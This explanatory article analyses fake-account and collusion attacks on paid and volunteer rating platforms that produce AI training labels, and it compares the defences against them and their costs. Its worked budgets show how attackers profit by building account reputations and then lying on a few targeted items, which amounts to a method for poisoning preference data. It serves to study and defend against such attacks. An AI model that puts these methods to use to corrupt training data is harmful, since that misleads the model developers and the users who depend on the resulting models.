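Blocking seems to hurt some of these businesses. A Kenyan who said he managed a team of workers told the reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he didn't know how it had found them. An American contractor in Germany said Outlier was banning many more people than before. Outlier wouldn't say whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. It told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it promptly investigates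 suspicious accounts.

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into...* summarises internal Scale AI documents that Inc. magazine obtained. The documents describe a programme in which experts were supposed to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said that many of these people still got paid and that some who were caught came back by hiding their location. One said the company did no background checks.

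A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything. The story and the company's response could both be partly true, because a company can filter out bad work and still fail to keep out the people who submit it. Someone who submits gibberish is much easier to catch than someone who does good work until they attack.

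### The attacker's budget

For an attacker who wants influence over the results, the total cost is

number of accounts × (price + labour − wages).

Price is the cost of getting one account. Labour is the attacker's cost of doing the honest work that builds the account's record, and wages are what the platform pays for that work.

Suppose an account gets full weight after 20 hours of good work. An attacker buys an account for $100 and hires someone to do the work for half of the $35 an hour that the platform pays. The platform pays $700 in total and the worker gets $350, so after the purchase price the attacker makes a profit of $250. In the opening example, seven accounts were enough to outvote five honest raters. Building up seven accounts this way would earn the attacker $1,750 before they cast any dishonest votes.

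The $100 and $35 figures are doubtful because both come from dealings with a seller who delivered nothing. At $10 an hour, the attacker would keep $5 an hour and break even after 20 hours. Whatever the true figures, a paid platform covers the cost of building a record as long as wages exceed the cost of labour. If an AI assistant does the work well enough to pass, labour costs almost nothing and the profit rises to nearly $600 per account.

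A volunteer site pays no wages, so the attacker bears the full cost of labour. If accounts are free and hired help costs $10 an hour, seven accounts with 20 hours of work each cost $1,400. The waiting period is therefore a real obstacle on a volunteer site, whereas on a paid site the attacker earns wages during it. On a site where a new visitor's vote counts at once, such as Arena, the attacker doesn't need to build up a record.

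Catching accounts before payday can turn the attacker's profit into a loss. Suppose the paid platform blocks half of the attacker's accounts after they have done the 20 hours of work and withholds their wages. The attacker now needs 14 accounts to end up with seven, which costs $1,400 in purchases and $4,900 in labour. The seven surviving accounts bring in $4,900, so the attacker loses $1,400 instead of earning $1,750. But any honest worker whom the platform blocks by mistake also loses 20 hours' pay.

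An attacker does honest work for the organiser while building a track record, but Yu (2008) points out in *SybilGuard* that fake accounts can later do much more harm than that work was worth. On a paid platform, the organiser has also paid full price for the work.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it stops | What it misses | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | One person opening many accounts in their own name | Rented identities | People without papers, or with reason to stay anonymous |
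| Deposit | Throwaway accounts | Attackers with money | Poor people |
| Probation | Accounts that attack as soon as they open | Patient attackers | Honest newcomers |
| Invitation | Strangers opening accounts in bulk | Members who invite their own fake accounts | People with no contacts on the site |
| Proof of personhood | One person enrolling twice | People who sell or lend their credential | People who can't easily enrol |

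None of these remedies stops collusion among real people who each hold one account.

A **deposit** gives an attacker something to lose. In the paid example, each account earns $250 before the attack. If the organiser catches one account in five, and only after paying it, the deposit would have to exceed $1,250 to wipe out that profit. That is about 36 hours' pay for an honest worker earning $35 an hour, or 250 hours' pay for one earning $5. Friedman and Resnick found the same problem with entry fees, since a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat keeps poor people out. They also note that a deposit, unlike a fee, requires an authority to decide who forfeits it. A platform could build up the deposit by holding back part of each payment. Workers then wouldn't need savings to join, but they would have to wait for money they had already earned.

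**Probation** costs an attacker more on an unpaid site than on a paid one, as the budget shows. It still delays an attacker on a paid platform, because replacing seven lost accounts takes another 140 hours of work. Organisers can use the work that people do on probation. They can build a record from the answers to gold questions, and compare the other answers with those of established raters without counting them as votes.

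**Requiring invitations** slows an attacker less than one might expect. If every account may invite two others each month, one dishonest member can have 2,187 accounts after seven months. Holding inviters responsible helps, for example by cutting their weight when accounts they invited misbehave. But people mostly invite friends and colleagues, so a site that grows by invitation may gain many members but few independent raters.

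**Proof of personhood** aims to show that an account belongs to a distinct human being without revealing which one. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receive one online identity. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two, which meets Douceur's condition that everyone take the test at once. The condition is realistic here because each person has only one body, so people have roughly equal resources.

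Friedman and Resnick described a similar approach that uses cryptography. A trusted intermediary checks a person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym for each site, without seeing the pseudonym. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope that contains a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The signature comes through onto the letter, and the person can later show the letter without revealing who they are. The intermediary keeps a list of who has received a certificate, so it can refuse a second request. A banned person can't come back under another certified name, and newcomers no longer need to be penalized for other people's whitewashing.

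The scheme assumes that the intermediary can check who people are, and it can't stop them from giving their certificates to someone else. A student who has no interest in rating AI answers loses nothing by selling one. The site also can't see the seller's real name, which makes such sales harder to trace.

### Identity checks and their legal limits

Paid platforms rely mostly on identity checks. These work against someone who invents a hundred names, but accounts that are sold or rented mostly use real names. When an account owner rents out a genuine passport and phone number, every document is valid but someone else does the work. Location checks can also fail, because a residential proxy sends the connection through a home in the right country. Douceur warned about relying on another organisation's records, because a change that organisation makes for unrelated reasons can remove the protection.

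A platform can respond by checking identity more often. If it asks for a video of the worker's face at random times, the account owner has to be available for every check. This makes renting out an account less convenient, although an owner who gets half the wages for doing nothing else may accept this. The platform can also record how people type and move the mouse, and look for a sudden change that suggests a different person has taken over.

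Both methods intrude on all honest workers, and they may be unlawful in Europe. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its treatment of Outlier workers, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026). Workers must submit identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company. In the complaints, noyb calls these checks invasive, says workers must repeat them without explanation, and argues that they break EU rules on biometric data. It also describes up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of an entire work session.

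Some of this tracking may serve to detect fraud. Outlier had told AlgorithmWatch that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" for that purpose. But according to The Standard, noyb also alleges that trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook receive personal data that can be used for targeted advertising. Sending them that data would be hard to justify as a way to keep out fake accounts.

The group wants regulators to fine Scale AI and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. It filed two complaints in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale AI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The regulators still have to decide whether the allegations are true and whether the practices break the law.

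EU law specially protects biometric data used to identify people, and it generally requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need. A platform would therefore face less legal risk if it checked each person's face at sign-up and again only when something specific looked wrong, deleted the video after the comparison, and kept advertising trackers off the pages where people work. This would catch fewer rented accounts than constant surveillance, so the organiser would have to rely more on other defences.

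Pay can also undermine identity checks. According to a DiPLab researcher who interviewed workers, Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone working 12 of those hours without a break would have about three and a half minutes per task. Two people sharing an account around the clock would have twice as long, so such a bonus rewards the account sharing that the face checks are supposed to prevent.

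## Limiting what a group of accounts can change

Some attackers will pay for their accounts, pass the identity checks and wait out the probation period. The organiser then has to limit how much damage those accounts can do together. Researchers have proved several such limits, but most apply to total or average damage, so an attacker who only wants to change a few answers can still do so.

### Earning a good record and then spending it

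An attacker can answer honestly until an account has a high weight, then lie on the few items they care about. Economists studied the general idea in models of repeated games. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that a player in such a game can profit by building a reputation for being a type of player they are not.

Under the log-odds formula, an account with 95% accuracy has a weight of 2.94. It takes four honest raters with 70% accuracy to outvote that account, and 35 to outvote ten accounts like it.

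A few lies hardly affect a long record. Suppose an account gets 95% of 1,000 items right and then lies on ten more. Even if the organiser discovers every lie, the account's accuracy falls only to 94.1% and its weight to 2.76, so it still takes four honest raters to outvote it. The organiser usually won't discover the lies, because the attacker lies on items with no known answer.

Overall accuracy can even improve during the attack. Suppose one person's two accounts, each with a weight of 2.94, join five honest raters who are each right 70% of the time on 1,000 yes-or-no items. The two accounts always give the same answer, and their combined weight of 5.89 exceeds the honest raters' 4.24, so they decide every item. If the attacker answers 990 items with 95% accuracy and lies on the other ten, the group gets those ten wrong but still gets 94% of all the items right. A majority vote of the five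 honest raters alone would have got 84% right.

The formula fails here because it assumes that an account is as accurate on this item as it was on earlier ones. If one in 20 accounts with a 95% record would lie on a particular question, votes from such accounts are right only 90% of the time on that question, and each should have a weight of about 2.2. This is another reason to cap individual weights, and to set the cap lower when more is at stake. But ten accounts with weights capped at 2.2 can still outvote 25 honest 70% raters.

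### How planted answers affect truth discovery

In an earlier example, two accounts with identical answers were enough to mislead truth discovery. *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested a larger attack in a simulation of 100 workers answering four-option questions. One attacker controlled 60 of the workers, who gave the same answer to each question about 90% of the time. The combined answers were right about 25% of the time, no better than guessing, and making the honest workers more accurate barely helped.

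Jin and colleagues added fake accounts to four real datasets and varied their number, their accuracy and how often they colluded. CRH, the truth-discovery method that weights workers by their share of the total error, lost more accuracy than methods that also used gold questions or reputations. Splitting the fake accounts between two independent attackers weakened the attack, because each attacker then had half as many coordinated votes. Adding more attackers made little further difference.

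In both sets of tests, the fake accounts gave poor answers throughout. Yuan and colleagues excluded strategic attackers, arguing that such attacks take a lot of manual work, but an attacker who wants to change a few valuable answers may be willing to do that work. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, considered attackers who know every honest worker's answers and have unlimited computing power. They proved that existing methods for combining labels can perform very badly against such attackers.

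### Letting influence grow only through proven help

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the influence limiter, an algorithm that Resnick and Sami had introduced a year earlier for systems that predict whether a user will like an item. Other people's ratings arrive one at a time, and each shifts the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the system can measure how much each earlier rating reduced or increased the prediction's error.

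An account can do at most as much harm on the next item as the net good it has done so far, plus a small allowance of c/n, where c is the total damage the organiser can tolerate and n is the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand. An attacker with n accounts can't do more than c more harm than good, however they use them. This limit doesn't depend on how many other raters are honest, because each account's influence comes from its own measured contribution.

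A simple version of the rule gives each account a balance that starts at c/n. The outcome is 1 if the user likes the item and 0 if not, and a prediction's error is the squared difference between it and the outcome. When an account suggests a prediction, the system moves the current prediction towards it by a fraction of the gap between them. That fraction equals the account's balance, up to a maximum of 1. After the user rates the item, the system subtracts the suggestion's error from the earlier prediction's error, multiplies the result by the same fraction and adds it to the account's balance.

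Suppose the organiser wants to limit 1,000 fake accounts to one unit of damage in total, which is the damage done by turning one perfect prediction into a completely wrong one, so each account starts with a balance of 0.001. If the current prediction is 50% and a new rater suggests 90%, the prediction moves to 50.04%. If the user likes the item, the rater's balance grows by 24% to 0.00124. If the user dislikes it, the balance shrinks by 56% to 0.00044. The balance can't become negative, because no prediction can have an error greater than 1.

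An account gains no reputation by repeating what the system already predicts, because its rating doesn't change the prediction. This makes it harder to build a reputation by following established raters.

Honest newcomers also have to wait for full influence, which they get when their balance reaches 1. Suppose the prediction is 50% before a rater arrives. A rater who is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence typically needs about 60 items to reach that balance. A rater who is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence needs about 320. Protecting against a million fake accounts instead of 1,000 would double both figures.

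Resnick and Sami proved that the information the limiter discards from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). In 2008 they also proved that any method with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard an amount that grows at the same rate, because lucky guessers can look like experts for a while. If 1,000 accounts guess at random on yes-or-no questions, about one will get the first ten right, and if a million do, about one will get the first 20 right. The more fake accounts there may be, the longer the record the organiser needs before trusting anyone. If the number of fake accounts had no limit, a robust system would have to ignore every honest rater too, so the limiter still depends on accounts being hard to create in large numbers.

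### What the influence limiter leaves open

The costly-voting rules of Wagman and Conitzer limit how much each extra vote can change any single decision. The influence limiter instead limits net damage across all items, so that helpful raters can gain influence and the system can use more of what they know. An attacker whose accounts have reduced total error by five units can therefore later increase it by five units plus the starting allowance, and can concentrate that damage on a few items.

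Whether this is acceptable depends on how important those items are. Helping with 100 trivial items doesn't make up for corrupting an important one. The organiser can allow for this by multiplying the error on each item by its importance. An account would then need a balance of 100 to fully control the prediction on a question that matters 100 times as much as usual.

The limiter also needs the right answers. A recommender system gets them when users rate items, but an organiser collecting labels has to check some items itself. If it checks a random tenth of the items after the votes are in, the limit on expected net damage becomes ten times as large, because nine in ten lies carry no penalty. If the attacker can tell in advance which items will be checked, the limit gives the unchecked items no protection.

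Resnick and Sami also acknowledge that their measure counts only the immediate change a rating makes to the prediction. A rating can affect how the system interprets later ratings too, and an attacker who knows the algorithm may be able to predict and exploit that effect.

### Starting trust at zero

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) addresses a similar problem for sites such as Digg, where users voted for news stories they found interesting. It recommends stories to one user at a time, learns from that user's verdicts and gives new accounts no trust.

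DSybil recommends a story if the people who voted for it have enough trust between them. If no story has enough, it picks one at random. If a random pick is good, DSybil divides a fixed amount of trust among the voters who had none, then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it. If a recommended story is bad, DSybil halves its voters' trust. Nobody gains trust when the user likes a story whose voters already had enough, because the extra votes weren't needed.

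This last rule stops fake accounts from building trust by voting for stories that would have succeeded anyway. But it can also allow what Yu and colleagues call a "choking attack", in which fake accounts cast just enough useful votes to stop honest accounts from gaining trust.

The number of bad recommendations is at most proportional to D × log M. M is the largest number of fake accounts that vote for any one story, and D is the smallest number of honest, like-minded voters who together voted for a large share of the good stories. D tends to be small because a few people vote on very many stories. The logarithm comes from the doubling. If a billion fake accounts vote for the same good story as an honest newcomer, the newcomer receives about a billionth of the shared trust, but about 30 doublings make up for that.

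In simulations based on a year of Digg data, each story had an average of 1,239 honest voters and up to ten billion fake ones. About 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad. This fell to 6% if the user had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and to 4% if they had used it for a month.

These results are compatible with Resnick and Sami's proof because DSybil's losses still grow with the number of fake voters. DSybil can limit that number by requiring every account, once a story has too many votes, to solve a weekly puzzle that takes a computer one minute. Keeping ten billion accounts active would take a million computers running continuously.

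Probation doesn't stop patient attackers, and Yu and colleagues add that the user may not benefit from the votes cast during it. If accounts become trusted after voting for ten good stories, the system doesn't use those ten votes, so they don't help the user before the attacker starts to cheat.

DSybil suits someone who wants a few good items out of many. It could help select examples for a training set, but it isn't designed to decide which answer is better in every preference pair.

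### Guarantees for any honest group

The influence limiter and DSybil both judge accounts by their usefulness to one user, or to a group of users who get the same recommendations. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, proved a guarantee for many groups at once. In his model, two users meet in each round and decide whether to deal with each other, and each learns their own gain or loss. The model also covers users choosing films or restaurants. His protocol ensures that any group of users who follow it does almost as well as if its members had dealt only with each other from the start. The guarantee therefore covers people with incompatible tastes without the organiser having to divide them into groups first.

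If users have k dealings each on average, each dishonest user adds a loss that grows at most in proportion to k^(2/3). The loss per dealing therefore halves each time the number of dealings per user grows eightfold. Christiano also proved that no protocol can reduce the loss below the order of k^(1/2), because honest users need that much experience to identify dishonest ones statistically.

The protocol assumes the system can verify identities. The total loss grows with the number of dishonest users, so someone who can open accounts for free can make the guarantee worthless. Christiano also notes that honest users don't always have an incentive to follow the protocol. For a rating platform, the result mainly shows that the damage from each account can be limited even when honest people disagree about what is good.

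### Checking a few items when most raters are hostile

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, asked how much an organiser must check personally if most raters may be hostile. In their setting, raters judge the quality of items, and the organiser wants to select the best ones. At least a known share α of raters is reliable. Reliable raters broadly agree with the organiser about which items are better, and their errors are independent. The other raters may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

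If reliable raters are in the minority, the organiser can't identify them from the ratings alone. Suppose 40 honest raters judge 1,000 items and an attacker controls another 60 accounts. The attacker can shuffle the list of items and have 40 of the accounts rate each item as an honest rater would rate the item now in its position. These accounts will agree with each other as well as the honest raters do and make the same kinds of mistakes. The organiser needs outside information to tell which group is honest.

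A few checks can be enough to distinguish the two groups. If half the items are good, the shuffled group's verdicts will be right about half the time, so its chance of getting all of ten randomly chosen items right is about 1 in 1,000. The honest group will usually get nearly all of them right.

Steinhardt and colleagues' method follows this idea. Each rater judges a random selection of items, and an algorithm looks for large groups of raters with similar opinions. Two raters may have no items in common, so the algorithm estimates the missing ratings from patterns in the whole table. If a fraction α of the raters are honest, there can be at most 1/α separate groups as large as the honest one. The organiser waits until everyone else has finished, so that the attacker can't adapt to its choices, then rates some random items and uses the opinions of the raters who agree best with those ratings.

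The algorithm also gives each rater the same number of top places. Without this rule, a spammer who rates half the items highly would have more influence than an honest rater who gives high ratings only to the best tenth.

Suppose the organiser wants to select a share β of the items, with an average quality within ε of the best possible selection on a scale from 0 to 1. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that it can succeed with 99% probability if the workload is at least a constant multiple of

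- log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²) items for the organiser
- 1/(βα³ε⁴) items for each rater.

When there are as many raters as items, neither workload grows with the number of items. An organiser with a million items needs to check no more of them than one with 100,000.

The raters' workload is the practical obstacle. If half the raters are reliable and the organiser wants the best half of the items with ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 740 items for the organiser and 160,000 for each rater. The unknown constants could change both figures, but 160,000 is far more than a crowd worker will do. Steinhardt and colleagues believe the raters' workload can probably be reduced, while the organiser's is already close to the minimum. For now, the theorem is more useful as evidence that a hostile majority can be overcome than as a practical method.

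The guarantee also covers only average quality. If an organiser selects 5,000 items with ε = 0.1, as many as 500 could be worthless items that replaced perfect ones. An attacker could therefore get one bad item selected without violating the guarantee.

### Testing a whole cluster with gold questions

A simpler method groups similar workers and tests each group on a few gold questions. Yuan and colleagues measure the similarity of two workers by taking the share of their common questions on which they agree and subtracting the share on which they disagree. They then multiply the result by

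2/(1 + 1.3^(−m)) − 1,

where m is the number of questions the workers have in common. The multiplier is 0.13 for one shared question and 0.86 for ten, so a single match counts for little.

The system repeatedly merges the two most similar groups of workers until no two groups are more alike than a normal worker and a fake one would be by chance, plus a small margin. It then takes each group's most common answer to each of ten gold questions and rejects groups that get fewer than 70% right (60% for a difficult dataset about dog breeds). Ten gold questions can test 60 accounts at once, whereas testing each separately would take 600 answers.

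In the simulation with 60 fake accounts out of 100, the method raised accuracy from about 25% to between 70% and 100%, depending on how accurate the honest workers were. It also worked well when the fake accounts deviated from the common answer up to 30% of the time. It worked less well when several attackers each controlled a separate group, or when the questions had only two options.

With two options, the method caught 83% of the fake accounts, and 84% of the accounts it flagged were fake. That means it wrongly flagged roughly nine or ten of the 40 honest workers. It still raised accuracy from 51% to 85%, but a platform that banned every flagged account would have lost those honest workers.

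Short gold tests are also unreliable when each question has two options. A group that guesses has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, compared with 0.4% with four options. With 30 gold questions and two options, the chance of getting at least 70% right falls to about 2%. An organiser collecting preference labels should therefore use a longer test.

Accounts that lie only when rating their targets will end up in the same cluster as the honest raters, so a test will not stop them, however long it is.

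### Penalising disagreement without any known answers

Jagabathula and colleagues look for suspicious workers without using gold questions. They assume that most workers are honest and treat unusual patterns of disagreement as a warning. They also propose two ways to assign penalties when workers disagree on a yes-or-no item.

The soft penalty divides a total penalty of 1 equally among the workers who gave the same answer to an item. If eight workers say yes and two say no, each yes voter gets a penalty of 1/8 and each no voter gets 1/2. A worker's score is the average of these penalties over all their items. Honest workers usually vote with the majority, so their scores stay low.

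A coordinated group can avoid high penalties by attacking items with few honest voters. If five fake accounts say no and three honest workers say yes, each fake account gets a penalty of 1/5 and each honest worker gets 1/3, so the attackers look more trustworthy than the workers they outvoted.

The hard penalty prevents this. On each disputed item, one worker on each side takes a full penalty of 1, and the system spreads these penalties as evenly as it can. It then adds up each worker's penalties instead of averaging them. If five fake accounts dispute 100 items that 50 honest workers labelled between them, each side takes 100 penalties, so each fake account gets 20 and each honest worker gets about two. A small group therefore becomes easier to spot as it attacks more items.

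The hard penalty works best against attackers who label many items, and the soft penalty against those who label few. An attacker who uses a good record to change a single answer adds at most one hard penalty, which is too little to notice.

No method that uses only the labels can do much better on thinly covered items. Suppose three perfectly reliable workers are the only honest people to label an item. Three attackers can label the same items as those workers, agreeing with them on every item except this one. If the two groups swapped names, the data would look the same, so anyone could only guess which answer is right. Jagabathula and colleagues used this argument to derive a lower bound on how many items k attackers can affect. The bound depends on which honest workers labelled which items. A method based on the hard penalty keeps the worst-case damage within a constant factor of that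 bound if each honest worker is either always right or guesses at random.

In tests on five real datasets with six methods for combining labels, using the penalties to remove up to ten workers improved accuracy by 9.8% on average. Those workers came from ordinary crowds, so the result shows that filtering out unusual workers can help, but not how well it stops a planned attack.

Even in an ordinary crowd, simple filters can remove honest raters. Someone who always answers yes may be a spammer, or may have received only items for which yes was correct. A rater who is right when the majority is wrong is also penalised for disagreeing, so the organiser needs other evidence before permanently lowering that rater's weight.

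### Keeping weights close to past approval

The method of Jin and colleagues, which ranks workers by approval rate, also works without gold questions. It looks for weights and answers that minimize

total weighted disagreement − λ × similarity of rankings.

The first term is small when workers with high weights agree with the estimated answers. The second term compares the ranking of workers by weight with their ranking by approval rate, and differences near the top count most. A larger λ keeps the weights closer to past approval. A group of new accounts can therefore agree on every answer and still not rank among the workers with the highest weights.

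When Jin and colleagues used approval rates only as the starting weights for other methods, accuracy barely improved. Their own method uses reputation in every round, but it only slightly outperformed the best competing method, which used gold questions. Correcting approval rates for short records helped only a little. In tests without attackers, the largest gain was less than one percentage point, on the dog-breed dataset.

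Jin and colleagues simulated the approval rates in these tests. They generated each honest worker's rate from that worker's accuracy, then added inflation and noise. They based the fake accounts' rates on the average accuracy of all workers, so those accounts had ordinary reputations. This is a reasonable model of an attacker who uses many mediocre accounts, but not of one who buys well-rated ones or earns high approval before attacking. Against that second kind of attacker, the method could make things worse by keeping the weights of dishonest accounts high.

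Inflated rates can also cause problems. As the simulated rates approached 100%, accuracy fell on some datasets because the ranking no longer separated good workers from bad ones. An organiser should therefore test the method on its own workers before relying on it.

### Protecting the items that matter most

None of these defences reliably protects a single item targeted by accounts with good records. The organiser can make such an attack harder by assigning raters to items. If an attacker holds 50 of 1,000 accounts and raters choose their own items, all 50 can vote on the same one. If the organiser picks five raters at random for each item, about 77% of items will have none of the attacker's accounts on their panels, and the attacker can't choose which items its accounts rate. Random assignment is harder on anonymous public sites, because visitors may leave if they can't choose what to rate.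 Community Notes instead requires support from people who usually disagree with each other.

An organiser who relies only on random checks has to check many items to reliably catch a few lies. If an attacker lies on ten items and the organiser checks 5% of all items, the organiser has a 40% chance of checking at least one of the ten. Raising that chance to 95% would require checking about 26% of all items. The organiser can usually do less checking by covering every item where a wrong answer would be especially harmful, and a smaller random sample of the rest.

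A rater who is right 95% of the time will occasionally be wrong, so one wrong answer is not proof of manipulation. But five such raters answering independently would all be wrong on the same yes-or-no item only about three times in ten million, unless the item is unusually misleading. An organiser who finds that this has happened should examine the five accounts together and review other items where their answers decided the result.

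The table compares what each defence needs and what it limits.

| Defence | Honest raters needed | Cost or number of accounts | Checking needed | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence limiter | No minimum | The organiser must limit the number of fake accounts | The outcome of items, or of a random sample | Total harm minus total help |
| DSybil | A few active raters with similar taste | The system must limit fake votes on each item | The user's verdict on each recommendation | Number of bad recommendations |
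| Christiano's protocol | No minimum, but each honest user loses more as their share falls | The system must verify identities | Each user's own gains and losses | Loss compared with dealing only with honest users |
| Trusted reference | A known minimum share, which can be below half | Accounts must cost enough to preserve that share | The organiser's ratings of a random sample | Loss of average quality in the selected items |
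| Cluster testing | No proven minimum | No set cost, but fake accounts must behave alike | Gold questions for each cluster | No proven limit |
| Disagreement penalties | A majority | Accounts must cost enough to keep attackers in the minority | None | Number of items attackers can affect |
| Past approval | No proven minimum | Good reputations must be hard to buy or earn | None beyond earlier requesters' approvals | No proven limit |

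## Telling an inaccurate rater from one who disagrees

Agreement with an accepted answer measures accuracy only if the question has one right answer. It works for the year a treaty was signed, but not for which of two jokes is funnier. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) points out that high agreement isn't a goal when an organiser is collecting opinions. Preference labels often mix fact and taste, since one rater may choose an answer because its facts are correct and another because its tone is kinder. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that raters using the same instructions may disagree because they interpret an item differently or one of them wasn't concentrating. An organiser should lower a rater's weight for poor concentration, but not for a different interpretation.

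### How an honest minority loses its influence

Suppose 80 raters belong to one group and 20 to another, and they all answer questions with two options. The groups agree on 70% of the questions and disagree on the other 30%. Each rater gives their own group's answer 90% of the time and the other answer by mistake 10% of the time.

If the answer key reflects the larger group's view, the 80 raters score 90%. The other 20 score 90% on the shared items but only 10% on the contested ones, or 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% overall. The log-odds formula therefore cuts each minority rater's weight from 2.20 to 0.66, and the minority's share of the total weight falls from 20% to 7%. Truth discovery that estimates one accuracy per rater has much the same effect without an answer key, because the larger group outvotes the smaller one on the contested items and its view becomes the estimated truth.

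When all 100 people vote, the minority loses the contested items with or without weights. But most items get only a few votes, and with weights, one majority rater on a panel of four can outvote three minority raters. The organiser also loses information on the shared items, because the minority's votes count for less there too, even though they are just as accurate as everyone else's. If the organiser reports how divided people are, weighting will understate the division, because it lowers the minority answer's share of the vote on a contested item from 26% to 16%.

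Filters can exclude the minority completely. A minority that scores 66% would usually miss the 70% pass mark in the previous section's cluster test. Penalties for disagreeing with other raters affect the same people.

### Tests that separate the two cases

The table compares a minority rater with a careless rater who matches the answer key 66% of the time on every item. It assumes slips are independent, even when a rater answers the same question twice.

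| | Minority rater | Careless rater |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the answer key overall | 66% | 66% |
| Agrees with a majority rater | 63% | 63% |
| Matches the key on shared items | 90% | 66% |
| Matches the key on contested items | 10% | 66% |
| Agrees with another rater of the same kind | 82% | 55% |
| Gives the same answer when asked again | 82% | 55% |

An organiser who looks only at the first two rows can't tell these people apart.

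**Asking the same questions again** helps distinguish a minority rater, who has a stable view, from a careless one. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between stability (agreeing with oneself over time), reproducibility (agreeing with other raters) and accuracy (agreeing with a standard). If the organiser repeats 20 questions and flags anyone who gives fewer than 14 matching answers, it will wrongly flag about 5% of minority raters and miss about 13% of careless ones.

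Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest making 5% to 8% of each rater's items repeats of earlier ones, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. They want 15 to 20 repeats per rater, so each rater has to label a few hundred items. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 job.

Honest people are often less consistent than assumed in the table. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%). A rater who gets many close comparisons will look unreliable, so an organiser should compare raters on repeats of similar difficulty.

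People can also change their answers because they now understand the task better. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but each rater's new scores correlated less with that rater's earlier ones, at 0.58 and 0.42.

When raters differ from each other but each is consistent, that suggests real disagreement. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged how similar pairs of AI answers were in meaning. Agreement between raters was modest, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But when the researchers repeated pairs with the two answers in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale.

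Giving the same answer when a question is repeated doesn't prove that a rater is careful, because someone who always clicks "no" will do that too. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a language model repeated its own judgments of research papers more reliably than people did, and warned that it could be repeating the same bias each time. Repeating questions is therefore a poor way to catch automated accounts.

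Comparing a rater's results on factual and contested items can show more clearly whether the rater is inaccurate or disagrees. The minority rater will match the key on three or fewer of ten contested items about 99% of the time, while the careless rater will do so only about 2% of the time. This requires knowing which items are contested. If the organiser decides this from the votes, a group of careless raters can make an easy question look controversial. It is safer to have someone decide before the vote whether each item has a checkable answer.

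The organiser can also split a mixed question in two, asking first which answer is more accurate and then which one the rater prefers. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating questions won't reveal the problem. Clearer instructions would help more than changing either rater's weight.

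**Looking for structure** means checking whether dissenters agree with each other. In the example, minority raters agree with each other on 82% of items, while careless raters agree on 55%. The test works only if the dissenters share a view and have rated enough of the same items, so it can't identify a lone rater with an unusual but considered opinion.

### Estimating weights within groups

Once the organiser has found the groups, it can score each rater against their own group's answers. The 20 minority raters then score 90%, and their weight returns to 2.20.

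*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model that needs no answer key to tell inaccurate raters from those who disagree. It allows each group of raters to have its own correct answer to each item, and estimates how often each rater gives their group's answer instead of responding carelessly. On simulated data with 150 raters, split 80 to 20 between two groups, its estimates of the raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one correct answer for everyone.

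Recovering a small group's views takes many more answers per item. When the minority made up 30% of raters, NUTMEG recovered its views with 92% accuracy from five answers per item. With a 10% minority, it would have needed more than 15. Five randomly chosen raters will include nobody from a 10% minority on 59% of items, so an organiser who wants that group's view should assign its members deliberately.

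The organiser also has to choose the right groups, and demographic categories may not be enough. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Raters who had seen more abuse online gave higher scores, and more educated raters gave lower ones. But personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% with combinations of traits included. Most of the variation came from differences between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. Even so, an organiser who gave one weight to all graduates and another to everyone else would miss most of the disagreement.

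NUTMEG's results on real data were also mixed. Models trained on its labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness ratings. Grouping raters by how they answer may work better than grouping them by demographics, but Ivey and colleagues haven't tested this with NUTMEG.

### Should organisers remove inconsistent raters?

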